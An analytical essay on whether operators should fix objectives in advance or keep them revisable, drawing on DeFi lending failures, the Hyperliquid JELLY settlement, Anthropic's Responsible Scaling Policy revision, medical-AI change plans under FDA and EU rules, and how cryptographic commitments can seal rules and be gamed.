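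The Liquity team had to build a second protocol, with a new stablecoin called BOLD, and persuade people to move. In Liquity V2, which opened in January 2025, borrowers choose their own interest rate, and redemptions first affect those paying the lowest rates. Its main contracts again could not be changed. In February the team found a flaw in the pools where users deposit BOLD. Since nobody could repair it, the team asked users to withdraw and launched a corrected copy in May. Users therefore had to move their money twice in a few months.

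Fixed settings can also become dangerous without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a protocol lends up to 80% of the value of some collateral, and a forced sale normally recovers 90% of that value. If trading in the collateral declines and a forced sale recovers only 75%, the 80% limit no longer protects lenders, who lose five cents per dollar of collateral on a loan made at that limit. The stablecoin losses that Li and Xu measured arose in a similar way.

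Adjustable protocols have had expensive failures of their own. In September 2021 voters at Compound, another large lending protocol, approved a change to how it distributed its COMP token. A bug in the new code let some users claim far too much and initially put about $80 million of COMP at risk. Compound's governance process takes about a week, so nobody could stop the mistake quickly even though everyone could see it. In May 2023 an update to interest-rate settings on one of Aave's older markets, on the Polygon blockchain, was incompatible with that market's code. About $110 million of users' assets were stuck until a further vote fixed the problem.

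The power to adjust a system also doesn't help if nobody uses it in time. In November 2022 a trader borrowed a large amount of CRV from Aave to bet on a fall in its price. When the price rose instead, the forced sales of the trader's collateral didn't cover the debt, and Aave was left about $1.6 million short. Aave's DAO could have lowered the limits on borrowing CRV beforehand.

The two designs therefore fail differently. Liquity's first version became uncompetitive slowly, so its users had time to leave. Compound and Aave could respond to changes in the market, but a single bad update affected everyone at once. The record favours adjustable settings for an operator who expects conditions to change a lot, as long as somebody competent tests each change. None of these failures involved voters trying to enrich themselves, so they provide little evidence about voters' honesty.

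### The JELLY squeeze

People argued about honesty after Hyperliquid's validators closed the JELLYJELLY market on 26 March 2025. The contract was a perpetual future, a bet on a coin's price that has no end date. Someone who is short gains when the price falls and loses when it rises.

The blockchain analytics firm Arkham traced the trader's positions to three accounts. One held a short position of about $4.1 million, and the other two held long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million, for a total of roughly $8 million. The coin cost about one cent at the time, so the short covered more than 400 million coins, or around two-fifths of all the coins in existence. Nobody could have closed a position that large without moving the price.

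The trader then removed collateral from the short account while the coin's price rose on other markets. The exchange's software began to close the position, as it does whenever an account can no longer cover its losses. Too few traders were willing to take the other side, so the position passed to the exchange's communal vault, where ordinary users deposit money and share the profits and losses. Because it now held the short, the vault lost about $4 million each time the price rose another cent. Other traders noticed and bought more, and two large rival exchanges, Binance and OKX, announced their own JELLYJELLY futures the same day. As the losses mounted, the validators voted to delist the contract and settled it at $0.0095, far below the market price.

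Defenders of the decision can say that the validators were handling a case the contract didn't cover. Settling a contract at the market price depends on there being a real market, and by then one trader's scheme had produced the price. The settlement price was not arbitrary either, because it was the trader's own entry price and so denied them a profit from the squeeze. Arkham estimated that the trader lost up to about $1 million. The decision rescued ordinary depositors, among others, and the exchange promised to compensate honest traders on the other side.

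The less charitable reading is that the validators changed an observation point after seeing that the original would cost their side money. The contract specified a price feed for settlement, and the validators replaced the feed's price with their own. The exchange's foundation controlled most of the votes. Gracy Chen, who runs the competing exchange Bitget, compared Hyperliquid to FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' money. She had a commercial interest in the comparison, but traders who had bought the coin in good faith had the same complaint.

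An incident two weeks earlier complicates both readings. On 12 March another trader withdrew collateral from a very large bet on ether, and the same vault lost about $4 million taking the bet over. That time the exchange accepted the loss and tightened its borrowing limits. Defenders can answer that this trader had exploited the exchange's rules without faking the price of ether, and critics that the exchange could afford to lose $4 million, while the JELLYJELLY loss was still growing.

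Closing the market was a rescue, and almost any exchange would want the power to do it, but the choice of price is harder to defend. The vault had taken over the short at slightly above $0.0095, which is why it ended with a profit. Settling at the vault's entry price would have stopped the loss without giving it a gain. The validators had never written down when they would overrule the price feed, so nobody can know whether they would have done so if the vault had been winning.

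### Anthropic's change of risk tolerance

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed the risk tolerance in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had published the policy in 2023, long before it had models that would test the stricter parts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to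 regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a public Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The company weakened its promises about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it did not lower any already in place.

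Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one developer can't control the total risk. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic adds that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available.

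Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, goes further, arguing that the old commitments were doing harm. Some goals, such as robust defences against people misusing the models to make weapons, were ambitious but achievable, and the policy had pushed the company to meet them. Others, such as protecting models from the best-resourced governments, could not be met in time without a pause that might last years. Karnofsky thinks such a pause would have helped competitors more than it helped safety. He also says the commitments gave everybody a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a line, since the company might have to stop if staff concluded that it had. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

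Fixing the standard in advance is usually meant to stop people from changing it to suit the result, but Karnofsky worries that they will then shade the measurement instead. A severe fixed penalty gives them a reason to, and if the same people take the measurement and face the penalty, fixing the threshold won't keep them honest.

The timing allows a less flattering interpretation. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the company announced on 10 February that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, so the company no longer had to produce the safety argument that crossing the old threshold would have required. On the other hand, Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before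 the announcement. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though it had concluded that the threshold did not require one.

Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic gained support and goodwill from commitments that its employees defended as firm. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, one senior employee replied that the conditions were very clear. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out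 that the policy had always allowed revision.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now offers statements of intent rather than commitments, and that outsiders must decide whether to trust its leaders. He credits the company with admitting the change before it had to break a promise. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would abandon under pressure. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

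Anthropic has since revised the policy at least four more times, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Not all of these changes loosened it. In April, for example, the company gave the power to approve the choice of external reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults about the policy.

Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race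 where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is some evidence that a developer can act cautiously without a rule forcing it to. But Amodei chose its length himself, and six weeks is short compared with the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared the old policy might require. The delay also came less than two weeks after a stock market flotation that, by Ortutay's account, raised $81 billion. With that much at stake, the company could easily have decided differently, and its policy would have allowed it to.

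### Trusting the reviser

Opponents of open revision reply that it protects only people who trust whoever does the revising. Its supporters can answer that fixed rules require trust too. Liquity's users had to trust that its developers had chosen the right rules in 2021 and, four years later, that they had written the second version without a serious bug. But users can inspect a fixed rule, or pay an expert to do so, before depositing any money, which they can't do with a change that hasn't been made yet.

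Another check on the reviser is that people who lose trust can leave, but this protects only some of those affected. It works fairly well for depositors who have time to withdraw before a change takes effect. It does nothing for a rejected loan applicant, or for the public if an AI company misjudges a catastrophic risk. Traders in the JELLYJELLY market learned of the new price only after their positions had been settled at it. Distrust also did little lasting damage to Hyperliquid, whose monthly trading volume reached new records within a few months.

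The better answer is to take the decision to revise away from anyone who profits from it. Courts fill the gaps in contracts partly because judges have no stake in the deal. Russell's machine is supposed to learn from the people it serves, who may not be the people who run it. Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators so that no single interest captures the process. By this standard, the wrong people made the best-known revisions. Token holders who may also be borrowers vote on Aave's limits, Hyperliquid's foundation had most of the votes on a loss in its own vault, and Anthropic's board approved a change that spared Anthropic a possible pause.

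Supporters of open revision can reply that these are failures of institutions and that the need to revise remains. That is fair, but it concedes that some things must be fixed in advance. A reviser is independent only if someone has chosen them, and decided what evidence they may use, before anyone knows who stands to lose.

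## The case for fixing the rules of revision in advance

People who would fix only the rules of revision accept both sides' complaints, that operators change objectives to suit themselves and that a setting nobody can change may become harmful. How well their compromise works depends on how much the right setting changes, how much of that change anyone can measure, and how biased the reviser is.

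### One model for all three positions

Suppose a lending protocol has to decide how much people may borrow against a certain token. The right limit, θ, depends on next year's market. Its average is 75% of the collateral's value, and its variance is σ². If the protocol uses a limit s, the loss is

L = (s − θ)²

so an error of two percentage points is four times as bad as an error of one.

An operator who fixes s at the average of θ has an expected loss of σ². A reviser who waits to learn θ but prefers limits b points too high sets s = θ + b, which causes a loss of b² every time. Under a contingent rule, the operator promises in advance to tie the limit to a measurement, such as how much of the token traders can sell in a day without moving its price. If the measurement explains a share R² of the variance in θ, the expected loss falls to (1 − R²)σ².

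Take σ² = 9, which puts the right limit typically about three points away from 75%, and a measurement with an R² of 0.7.

| Expected loss | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed at the average | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Limit open to the reviser | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Limit tied to the measurement | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The contingent rule beats a fixed limit whenever the measurement carries any information. It beats the reviser when R² is greater than 1 − b²/σ². This requires an R² above about 0.56 at b = 2 and above about 0.89 at b = 1, which is high for a market measurement. Once b reaches 3, any informative measurement is enough. Outsiders rarely know b, but they can estimate R² from past data, so a sceptic has more evidence for judging a rule than for judging a person.

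Many of the model's simplifications make the contingent rule look better than it is. The model assumes that whoever wrote the rule had no bias, that measuring costs nothing, that nobody can manipulate the measurement, and that the link between the measurement and θ stays as it was in the past. But it also favors the reviser by assuming that they see θ perfectly. A reviser whose errors have variance v causes a loss of b² + v. The model ignores time inconsistency, because its borrowers don't react to the limit they expect. It also treats limits that are too high and too low as equally bad, although a limit that is too high leaves lenders with unpaid debts and one that is too low only loses them some business.

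### Caps and escape clauses

A contingent rule needs a measurement that everyone can check, but the reviser often knows things that nobody else can verify. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, using a person who is tempted to spend too much now but will learn privately how badly they need the money. If an outsider could verify the need, a contract could depend on it, and temptation would cause no loss. When nobody can verify it, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best arrangement is just that minimum, and the person can choose freely above it.

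If left free, a person with the greatest need would spend more than their earlier self would have approved for any need, so freedom at that extreme has no value.

The lending model shows how much a cap of this kind can help. Suppose the right limit is equally likely to be anywhere within about 5.2 points of 75%, which gives the same variance of 9. The reviser may pick any limit up to a cap c. The best cap equals the average right limit in the cases where the cap binds:

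c = E[θ | θ > c − b]

For b = 2 this gives a cap of about 78.2%, and the expected loss falls from 4 to 3.0. For b = 4 the cap is about 76.2%, and the loss falls from 16 to 7.8, which is also better than fixing the limit. So with a mildly biased reviser, a simple cap that requires no measurement does nearly as well as a rule tied to quite a good measurement.

A cap will sometimes be badly wrong, so many rules add an escape clause. Monetary economists have described one that relies only on a penalty for using it. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Inflation stays lower on average, but the banker does too little to fight ordinary slumps. The government can dismiss the banker, but only by accepting a penalty. It would accept the penalty in an extreme slump but not over a small disagreement, so the banker gives way in an extreme slump. A lending protocol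 could copy this by making the reviser forfeit a deposit for overriding a fixed limit. If the deposit is worth 16 in the model's units, the reviser will override the limit only when they want to move it by more than four points.

The deposit can be useful even if nobody receives it. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the 2006 results and showed that the best contract can include deliberate waste, because attaching a penalty to the most tempting option discourages people from claiming a need they don't have.

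The other way to run an escape clause is to check the reviser's evidence. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds an audit that reveals what the reviser knows but uses resources. If audits use few enough resources, the best rule lets the reviser choose freely up to a threshold and request an audit to go beyond it. If the evidence supports the request, they get the setting that is right for everyone, without the extra they would have liked for themselves. In the lending example with b = 4, suppose each audit adds 4 to the loss, the same as being two points off. A cap of 71.8%, with audited exceptions whenever the right limit is above 73.8%, reduces the total loss to about 3.0, including the loss from audits.

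Auditing every case is never best, however cheap audits are. When audits are expensive, auditing only moderate requests sometimes works better, but the auditor must then stick to outcomes that everyone would later prefer to undo. An auditor who can't commit to that should use the threshold with an escape clause, if they audit at all.

In their 2016 working paper, Halac and Yared point to sales staff who can offer discounts up to a set percentage and need a supervisor's approval for more, and to Germany's limits on government borrowing. Until 2010, Germany could exceed its limit because of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which might describe almost any recession. That wording left much more to the judgement of the people who wanted to borrow than the clause used since, which requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. Parliament also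 has to approve the clause's use and a plan to pay down the extra debt.

### Speed limits, delays and approval

Operators can also limit how fast a setting changes. The Aave proposal would allow changes of at most half a percentage point, at least three days apart, so raising a limit from 75% to 80% would take about a month. Outsiders would have time to object, and a mistaken first step would do little damage. In a crash, though, lenders may need a limit to fall within hours. A protocol can allow for this by making tightening quick and loosening slow, but lowering the point at which forced sales begin can push borrowers into them overnight.

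A delay before a change takes effect gives people time to leave and makes the operator's knowledge less useful. A fund manager who changes λ in December for a verdict on the past year knows which strategy will win. If the new λ counts only from January, the manager has to guess. The delay only helps if it extends further than the operator can predict. A lender whose customers are already missing payments can roughly predict next month's defaults, so a week's notice won't stop it from choosing a flattering definition of default. A longer delay would prevent this, but it would also hold up honest repairs, as Compound's week-long voting process did.

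Independent approval is the practical version of Halac and Yared's audit, and it works only if the approver examines the evidence. Two Sigma recorded changes in tickets, but nobody reviewed them. Under the German clause, the approver is parliament, which is hardly independent because the governing parties usually have a majority there.

These limits depend on how easily someone can repeal them. If token holders can abolish the half-point cap with an ordinary vote, a majority that wants a five-point change can vote first to remove the cap and then to make the change. The rules of revision therefore need a slower procedure than the settings they govern, such as a larger majority and several months' notice. That procedure needs protection from change too, and eventually users must rely on a rule that nobody can change or on a person they have to trust. But the operator will need the slow procedure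 much less often than the quick one, so outsiders will have fewer decisions to watch.

### Changes that apply only to the future

Another approach lets the operator change almost anything, as long as the change applies only to future decisions. Mullally and Rossi proposed this for fund benchmarks. The political economist Andrew Hall suggests something similar for prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody has to decide what happened.

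Deciding how a prediction market should resolve can be difficult. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Hall describes a market on Venezuela's presidential election in which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders disagreed about whether the contract should follow official information or the consensus of credible reporting. On some platforms, token holders vote on such disputes and may have bet on the outcome themselves.

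Hall would have a large language model settle each contract, with the details locked in when the contract is created. The creator specifies the question, the exact version of the model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and commits to all of this on a blockchain. Traders can inspect these terms before they bet. When the event is over, the same model runs with the same prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid. People would still decide which models to trust and when to update the defaults, so new contracts could use a better model while existing contracts kept their original one.

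Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes but thinks predictability matters more, because traders who know a model's tendencies can allow for them in the price. That is plausible for a consistent tendency but less so for a single absurd ruling. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* adds that locked judges help only if their decisions are reproducible. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so locking the model and the prompt doesn't guarantee the same verdict. The arrangement also needs a fallback, chosen in advance, in case the developer withdraws the model before the contract ends.

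The bigger drawback of applying changes only to future cases is that existing errors stay in place. One of Hall's own examples is a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, whose outcome depended on the date shown by a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A better rule for the next contract wouldn't have helped them.

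For a bet that ends in a few weeks, this may be acceptable for the sake of certainty. It is more dangerous for loans with no end date. If a token becomes so hard to sell that an 80% limit no longer protects lenders, applying a lower limit only to new loans leaves all the old ones unsafe. A protocol that applies changes only to new loans should therefore give its loans an end date or state from the start which emergencies allow it to change existing ones.

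### What regulators already allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company that makes an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each.

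The conditions are fairly strict. The law firm Ballard Spahr, in *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), explains that the changes must be specific, verifiable and within the device's intended use. Other changes generally need a new submission. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, reports that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes. The August 2025 guidance is not binding, but section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA the power to authorise plans. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

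An update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, shows how such a plan works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions the new version had to meet. It had to reach the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, which measure how reliably it identifies people with and without the disease. The developers could not use the same patient's data in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

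The company changed the model but kept the same pass mark, so Fibresolve is a good precedent for planning improvements to a system and a weaker one for revising the objective by which people judge it. Such plans are still unusual. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on regulating medical AI, counts more than 1,500 authorised devices in the US and notes that companies generally lock them after authorisation.

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea with looser conditions. It places extra duties on high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements, and must repeat it after any substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a modification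 is substantial only if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the regulation doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be. A provider could write a plan that covered almost any change, and would then have nearly as much freedom as under open revision.

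In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks job applicants. Its staff later change the system's objective by adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls the vendor provided. They don't touch the code or the training data, but the system may now carry different risks. CERRE considers it unclear whether this is a substantial modification, and in June 2026 it was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines.

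In another case, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery and feeds its scores into others that advise on anaesthesia and monitor for complications. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The new scores are more accurate, but the other systems were set up for the old ones and may now work less well. A plan that covers one system can therefore miss the harm that an approved change does elsewhere.

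The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives operators a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve a system.

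### Changes that no trigger detects

The main objection to contingent rules is that a trigger can respond only to what somebody measures. Card companies, for instance, may not learn for days or weeks whether a payment was fraudulent. In the meantime, they watch for signs that their model has gone out of date, such as a change in incoming transactions. A common warning level is a population stability index above 0.2. This index measures how far a distribution has shifted and reaches roughly 0.2 if the share of payments that a model rates as risky rises from 20% to 40%.

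Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this kind of monitoring on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and divided the remaining data into five periods. He then altered the data in different ways and checked whether three monitors detected the changes. The monitors tracked the transactions' features and the model's scores and confidence, without using the true outcomes.

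| What changed | Periods in which monitoring noticed |
|---|---|
| The inputs | 5 of 5 |
| The inputs and their link to fraud | 5 of 5 |
| Only the link to fraud | 0 of 5 |

Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate and left their features alone, so that only the link between features and labels changed. In the last period, the monitor-based rating of the evidence behind the model's decisions was still 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for the unaltered data. The rating based on true outcomes was 0.008.

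This result was certain in advance, because a model that receives the same inputs gives the same scores, whether or not the payments turn out to be fraudulent. The experiment illustrates the blind spot well, but can't show how often real fraud patterns change in this way. Solozobov used one data set and artificial changes, and tested only three of the seven kinds of monitoring he describes. Customer complaints or early fraud reports might have revealed the problem, since they carry some information about outcomes. Still, card companies should expect the kind of change that the monitors missed, because fraudsters benefit from making their payments look ordinary.

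In the lending model, a broken link makes the contingent rule worse than having no rule. The limit still moves with the measurement, but its movements are now unrelated to θ. The expected loss rises from 2.7 to 9 + 6.3 = 15.3, because the rule adds its own variation to that of the market. The rule still beats a fixed limit if the link is broken less than half the time. To beat a reviser with b = 2, the link must work about 90% of the time.

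Solozobov proposes checking the true outcomes at regular intervals, whether or not an alarm has gone off. A card company could investigate a random sample of payments every month, much as medical researchers schedule interim analyses before a trial starts. The checks must be frequent enough to catch a failure before it does more damage than the company can accept. Frequent checks are feasible for card fraud, but a bank that makes five-year loans may have to wait years to find out whether its approval threshold was right.

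People can also manipulate a measurement that triggers a payment. Hall mentions a prediction market on territorial control in Ukraine that relied on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A rule that uses several independent sources is harder to manipulate but may respond more slowly.

Demanding proof has a drawback, because some of what a reviser knows will never appear in any measurement. *The Limits of Verifiability*, a theoretical paper, finds that requiring claims to rest on evidence improves communication when the two sides' interests differ a lot and hinders it when their interests are close. This matches the lending model, in which a reviser with b = 1 does better than the rule. An operator whose interests are close to its users' should therefore keep more room for judgement than one that profits from its own revisions, though the latter will also claim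 that its interests are close to its users'.

GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* observes that the prospect of radical change from advanced AI gives people more reason to make agreements beforehand, but also makes those agreements harder to write. In the model's terms, σ² goes up while nobody knows which measurement will still have a high R². A rule written for such conditions needs an expiry date, so that someone must re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

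## What a cryptographic commitment can guarantee

Whichever of the three positions an operator takes, outsiders need to know which version of the objective was in force when the results came in to judge those results. A cryptographic commitment can establish this without a trusted record-keeper, but most ways to cheat with one don't require breaking the cryptography.

### Sealing and opening an objective

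Suppose the operator of the trading model wants to seal next year's objective in December. The operator first writes it into a file, m, in one canonical form. A hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, gives unrelated results for "2" and "2.0". Without a canonical form, an honest operator whose software had only reordered the file's lines would fail the later check. *A SCITT Profile for Verifiable Audit Trails in Algorithmic Trading* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft specification for logging what trading algorithms do, avoids this problem by using a public standard that allows only one way to write the same data.

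The operator then draws a long random number, r, and publishes

C = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function. With SHA-256, which Kamimura uses, C is always 64 characters long.

C doesn't show when the operator computed it, so the date needs an independent record. A timestamping service can sign C together with the time, or the operator can write C into a public blockchain, which is very hard to backdate. At the end of the year the operator publishes m and r, and anyone can check that H(m, r) equals C. A match shows that the operator had this exact file by the time of the timestamp. It doesn't settle what the words in the file mean, so if m doesn't specify whether "return" is before or after fees, the operator can still choose later.

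Timestamping each decision separately would be slow for a system that makes thousands a day. The operator can instead build a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left, and timestamp only that value. About twenty hashes are then enough to prove that a tree of a million records contains a particular one. But the operator can still rewrite any record until the timestamp, so a daily timestamp is of little use for a model whose results are known within the hour. Kamimura makes outside timestamps optional and suggests intervals from a day down to a minute, depending on the grade of system.

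### Binding and hiding

A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find m, r, m′ and r′ with m ≠ m′ and H(m, r) = H(m′, r′). *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) describes hiding as a game in which a reader sees commitments to two known rules in random order and must guess which is which. The rules are hidden if no reader with realistic computing power can guess correctly with probability above ½ + ε, where ε is tiny.

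No commitment scheme can both hide the message and bind the operator to it against someone with unlimited computing power. If only one message fits the commitment C, a reader could find it by trying every possible message m and random number r. If several messages fit, the operator could search for a random number that opens C to a different one. A scheme that offers both properties therefore relies on at least one of these searches taking too long in practice.

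How strongly the commitment binds the operator depends on the length of C. An operator who wants to be able to open C as either of two files can write both before publishing anything, then keep changing r in each until a hash of one matches a hash of the other. With a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. If the operator publishes only the first 16 of the hash's 64 hexadecimal characters, it takes about 2³², or four billion, which an ordinary computer can manage in minutes.

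Careless formatting can break binding too. If the operator writes r directly after m, "λ=2" followed by "4719…" is the same text as "λ=24" followed by "719…", so both give the same C. Fixing the length of r in advance removes the ambiguity.

The commitment C relies on the random value r to hide the file's contents. Suppose a rival can guess everything in the file except λ, and knows that λ is one of 100 values from 0.1 to 10. If C were computed without r, the rival could hash all 100 versions in under a second, find the one that matches C and start predicting the model's trades. With a 256-bit r, the rival has to search 100 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations. The operator must keep r secret until it opens the commitment and draw a new r for every commitment, because a rival who has seen r needs only 100 guesses.

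Mathematicians may one day find a way to break a particular hash function, so a cautious operator can publish two commitments to the same file, made with unrelated functions and separate random numbers. The operator then can't swap the file unless both functions are broken, but a rival may be able to read it if either one is.

### Cheating with a sound commitment

Sealing a file takes almost no effort, so an operator can seal many and open only the most flattering. For example, a model that predicts each month whether a market will rise or fall has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of predictions over ten months. An operator who seals all of them in January will have a perfect forecast by November, with a valid hash and a genuine timestamp, and nobody who sees it can tell that 1,023 others exist. With an evaluation function, the operator may need to seal only two files, one with λ at 2 and one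 with λ at 4.

The remedy is a public register that numbers each decision and accepts only one commitment for it. The number should also be part of m, so that the operator can't reuse an old file. When the commitment is opened, the operator must reveal the whole sealed message. Otherwise, the operator could put all 1,024 forecasts into a Merkle tree, register the value at the top and reveal only one branch. Someone other than the operator should also decide what counts as a decision, because a fund company could follow the rule but defeat its purpose by starting ten funds, sealing one objective for each and advertising only the one that survives.

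Kamimura's log partly protects against missing entries. Its records are numbered consecutively, and the system regularly records that it is still running, so outsiders can spot a gap. Kamimura concedes that this can't guarantee a complete log, and an operator might also run a second model that it never registers.

An operator can also refuse to open a commitment that has become embarrassing, and a hash function cannot force it to reveal r. The usual remedy is a deposit that the operator loses if it misses the deadline. The deposit must be larger than what the operator would gain by not opening the commitment. A manager who would lose a $3 million performance fee by revealing the true λ will forfeit a $1 million deposit instead. When the commitment exists only to support a score, a simpler rule is to give an unopened commitment the lowest possible score.

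Either penalty also applies to an operator who has lost r by accident. Leaving a copy with someone else prevents that, but it requires a trusted keeper, which the commitment was supposed to replace. Canetti and colleagues retell how Goethe left a secret minimum price for one of his works with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. Splitting r among five trustees, so that any three can rebuild it, makes both a leak and a loss less likely.

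Privacy law can require an operator to delete data, which looks much like refusing to open a commitment. Kamimura lets the operator encrypt customers' details in the log and later destroy the key. The hashes still match, but nobody can read the details. The operator has to log the deletion, the reason and who authorised it. Since λ is not personal data, the operator should seal the objective separately, so that a request to delete customers' details never gives it an excuse to destroy the objective too.

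### Proving that decisions followed the sealed rule

Opening m shows which objective the operator sealed, but not that the system used it. If the operator also publishes the inputs, anyone can rerun the decisions. When the objective has to stay secret, a zero-knowledge proof can do the same job. For a decision y on an input x, the operator proves this statement:

I know m and r such that H(m, r) = C and f(x) = y, where f is the decision rule written in m.

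Readers see C, x and y. Many modern proofs express the whole calculation, including the hash, as additions and multiplications. The operator encodes the intermediate results in a polynomial and commits to it, and the verifier checks it at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁴ points, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

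Even a perfect proof can't hide what the decision reveals. When the trading model picks strategy A over B, readers learn that λ is below 2.4, and seven well-placed decisions could identify one value out of 100. In *Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading*, Kocaoğullar, Gervais and Livshits (2021) therefore have their bot trade on an exchange that conceals the bot's orders.

*Risk Assurance for Hedge Funds Using Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Szydlo, 2005) describes an early financial use. Investors want to know that a fund's risks suit them, while the manager wants to keep profitable positions secret. Szydlo's scheme lets the manager prove facts about the portfolio's risk without disclosing the portfolio.

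A kind of commitment that people can add up while it is still sealed shows how this is possible. If g and h are suitable public numbers, the manager seals a holding q as

C = g^q · h^r

Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the holdings, and raising one to the power w gives a commitment to w times the holding. Say a fund has $40 million in technology shares, $35 million in energy shares and $25 million in bonds. The investor and manager agree on a bad scenario in which these lose 50%, 40% and 4%. The investor can combine the three commitments into a commitment to the total loss without learning any of the holdings. That total is 20 + 14 + 1 = $35 million, and the manager proves only that it is below the agreed limit of $40 million.

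Such a proof covers only one constraint, and only at the moment the manager seals the holdings. The manager could sell risky positions the day before and buy them back the day after. The manager could also seal an imaginary portfolio, so the investor needs a bank or broker to confirm that the sealed holdings exist.

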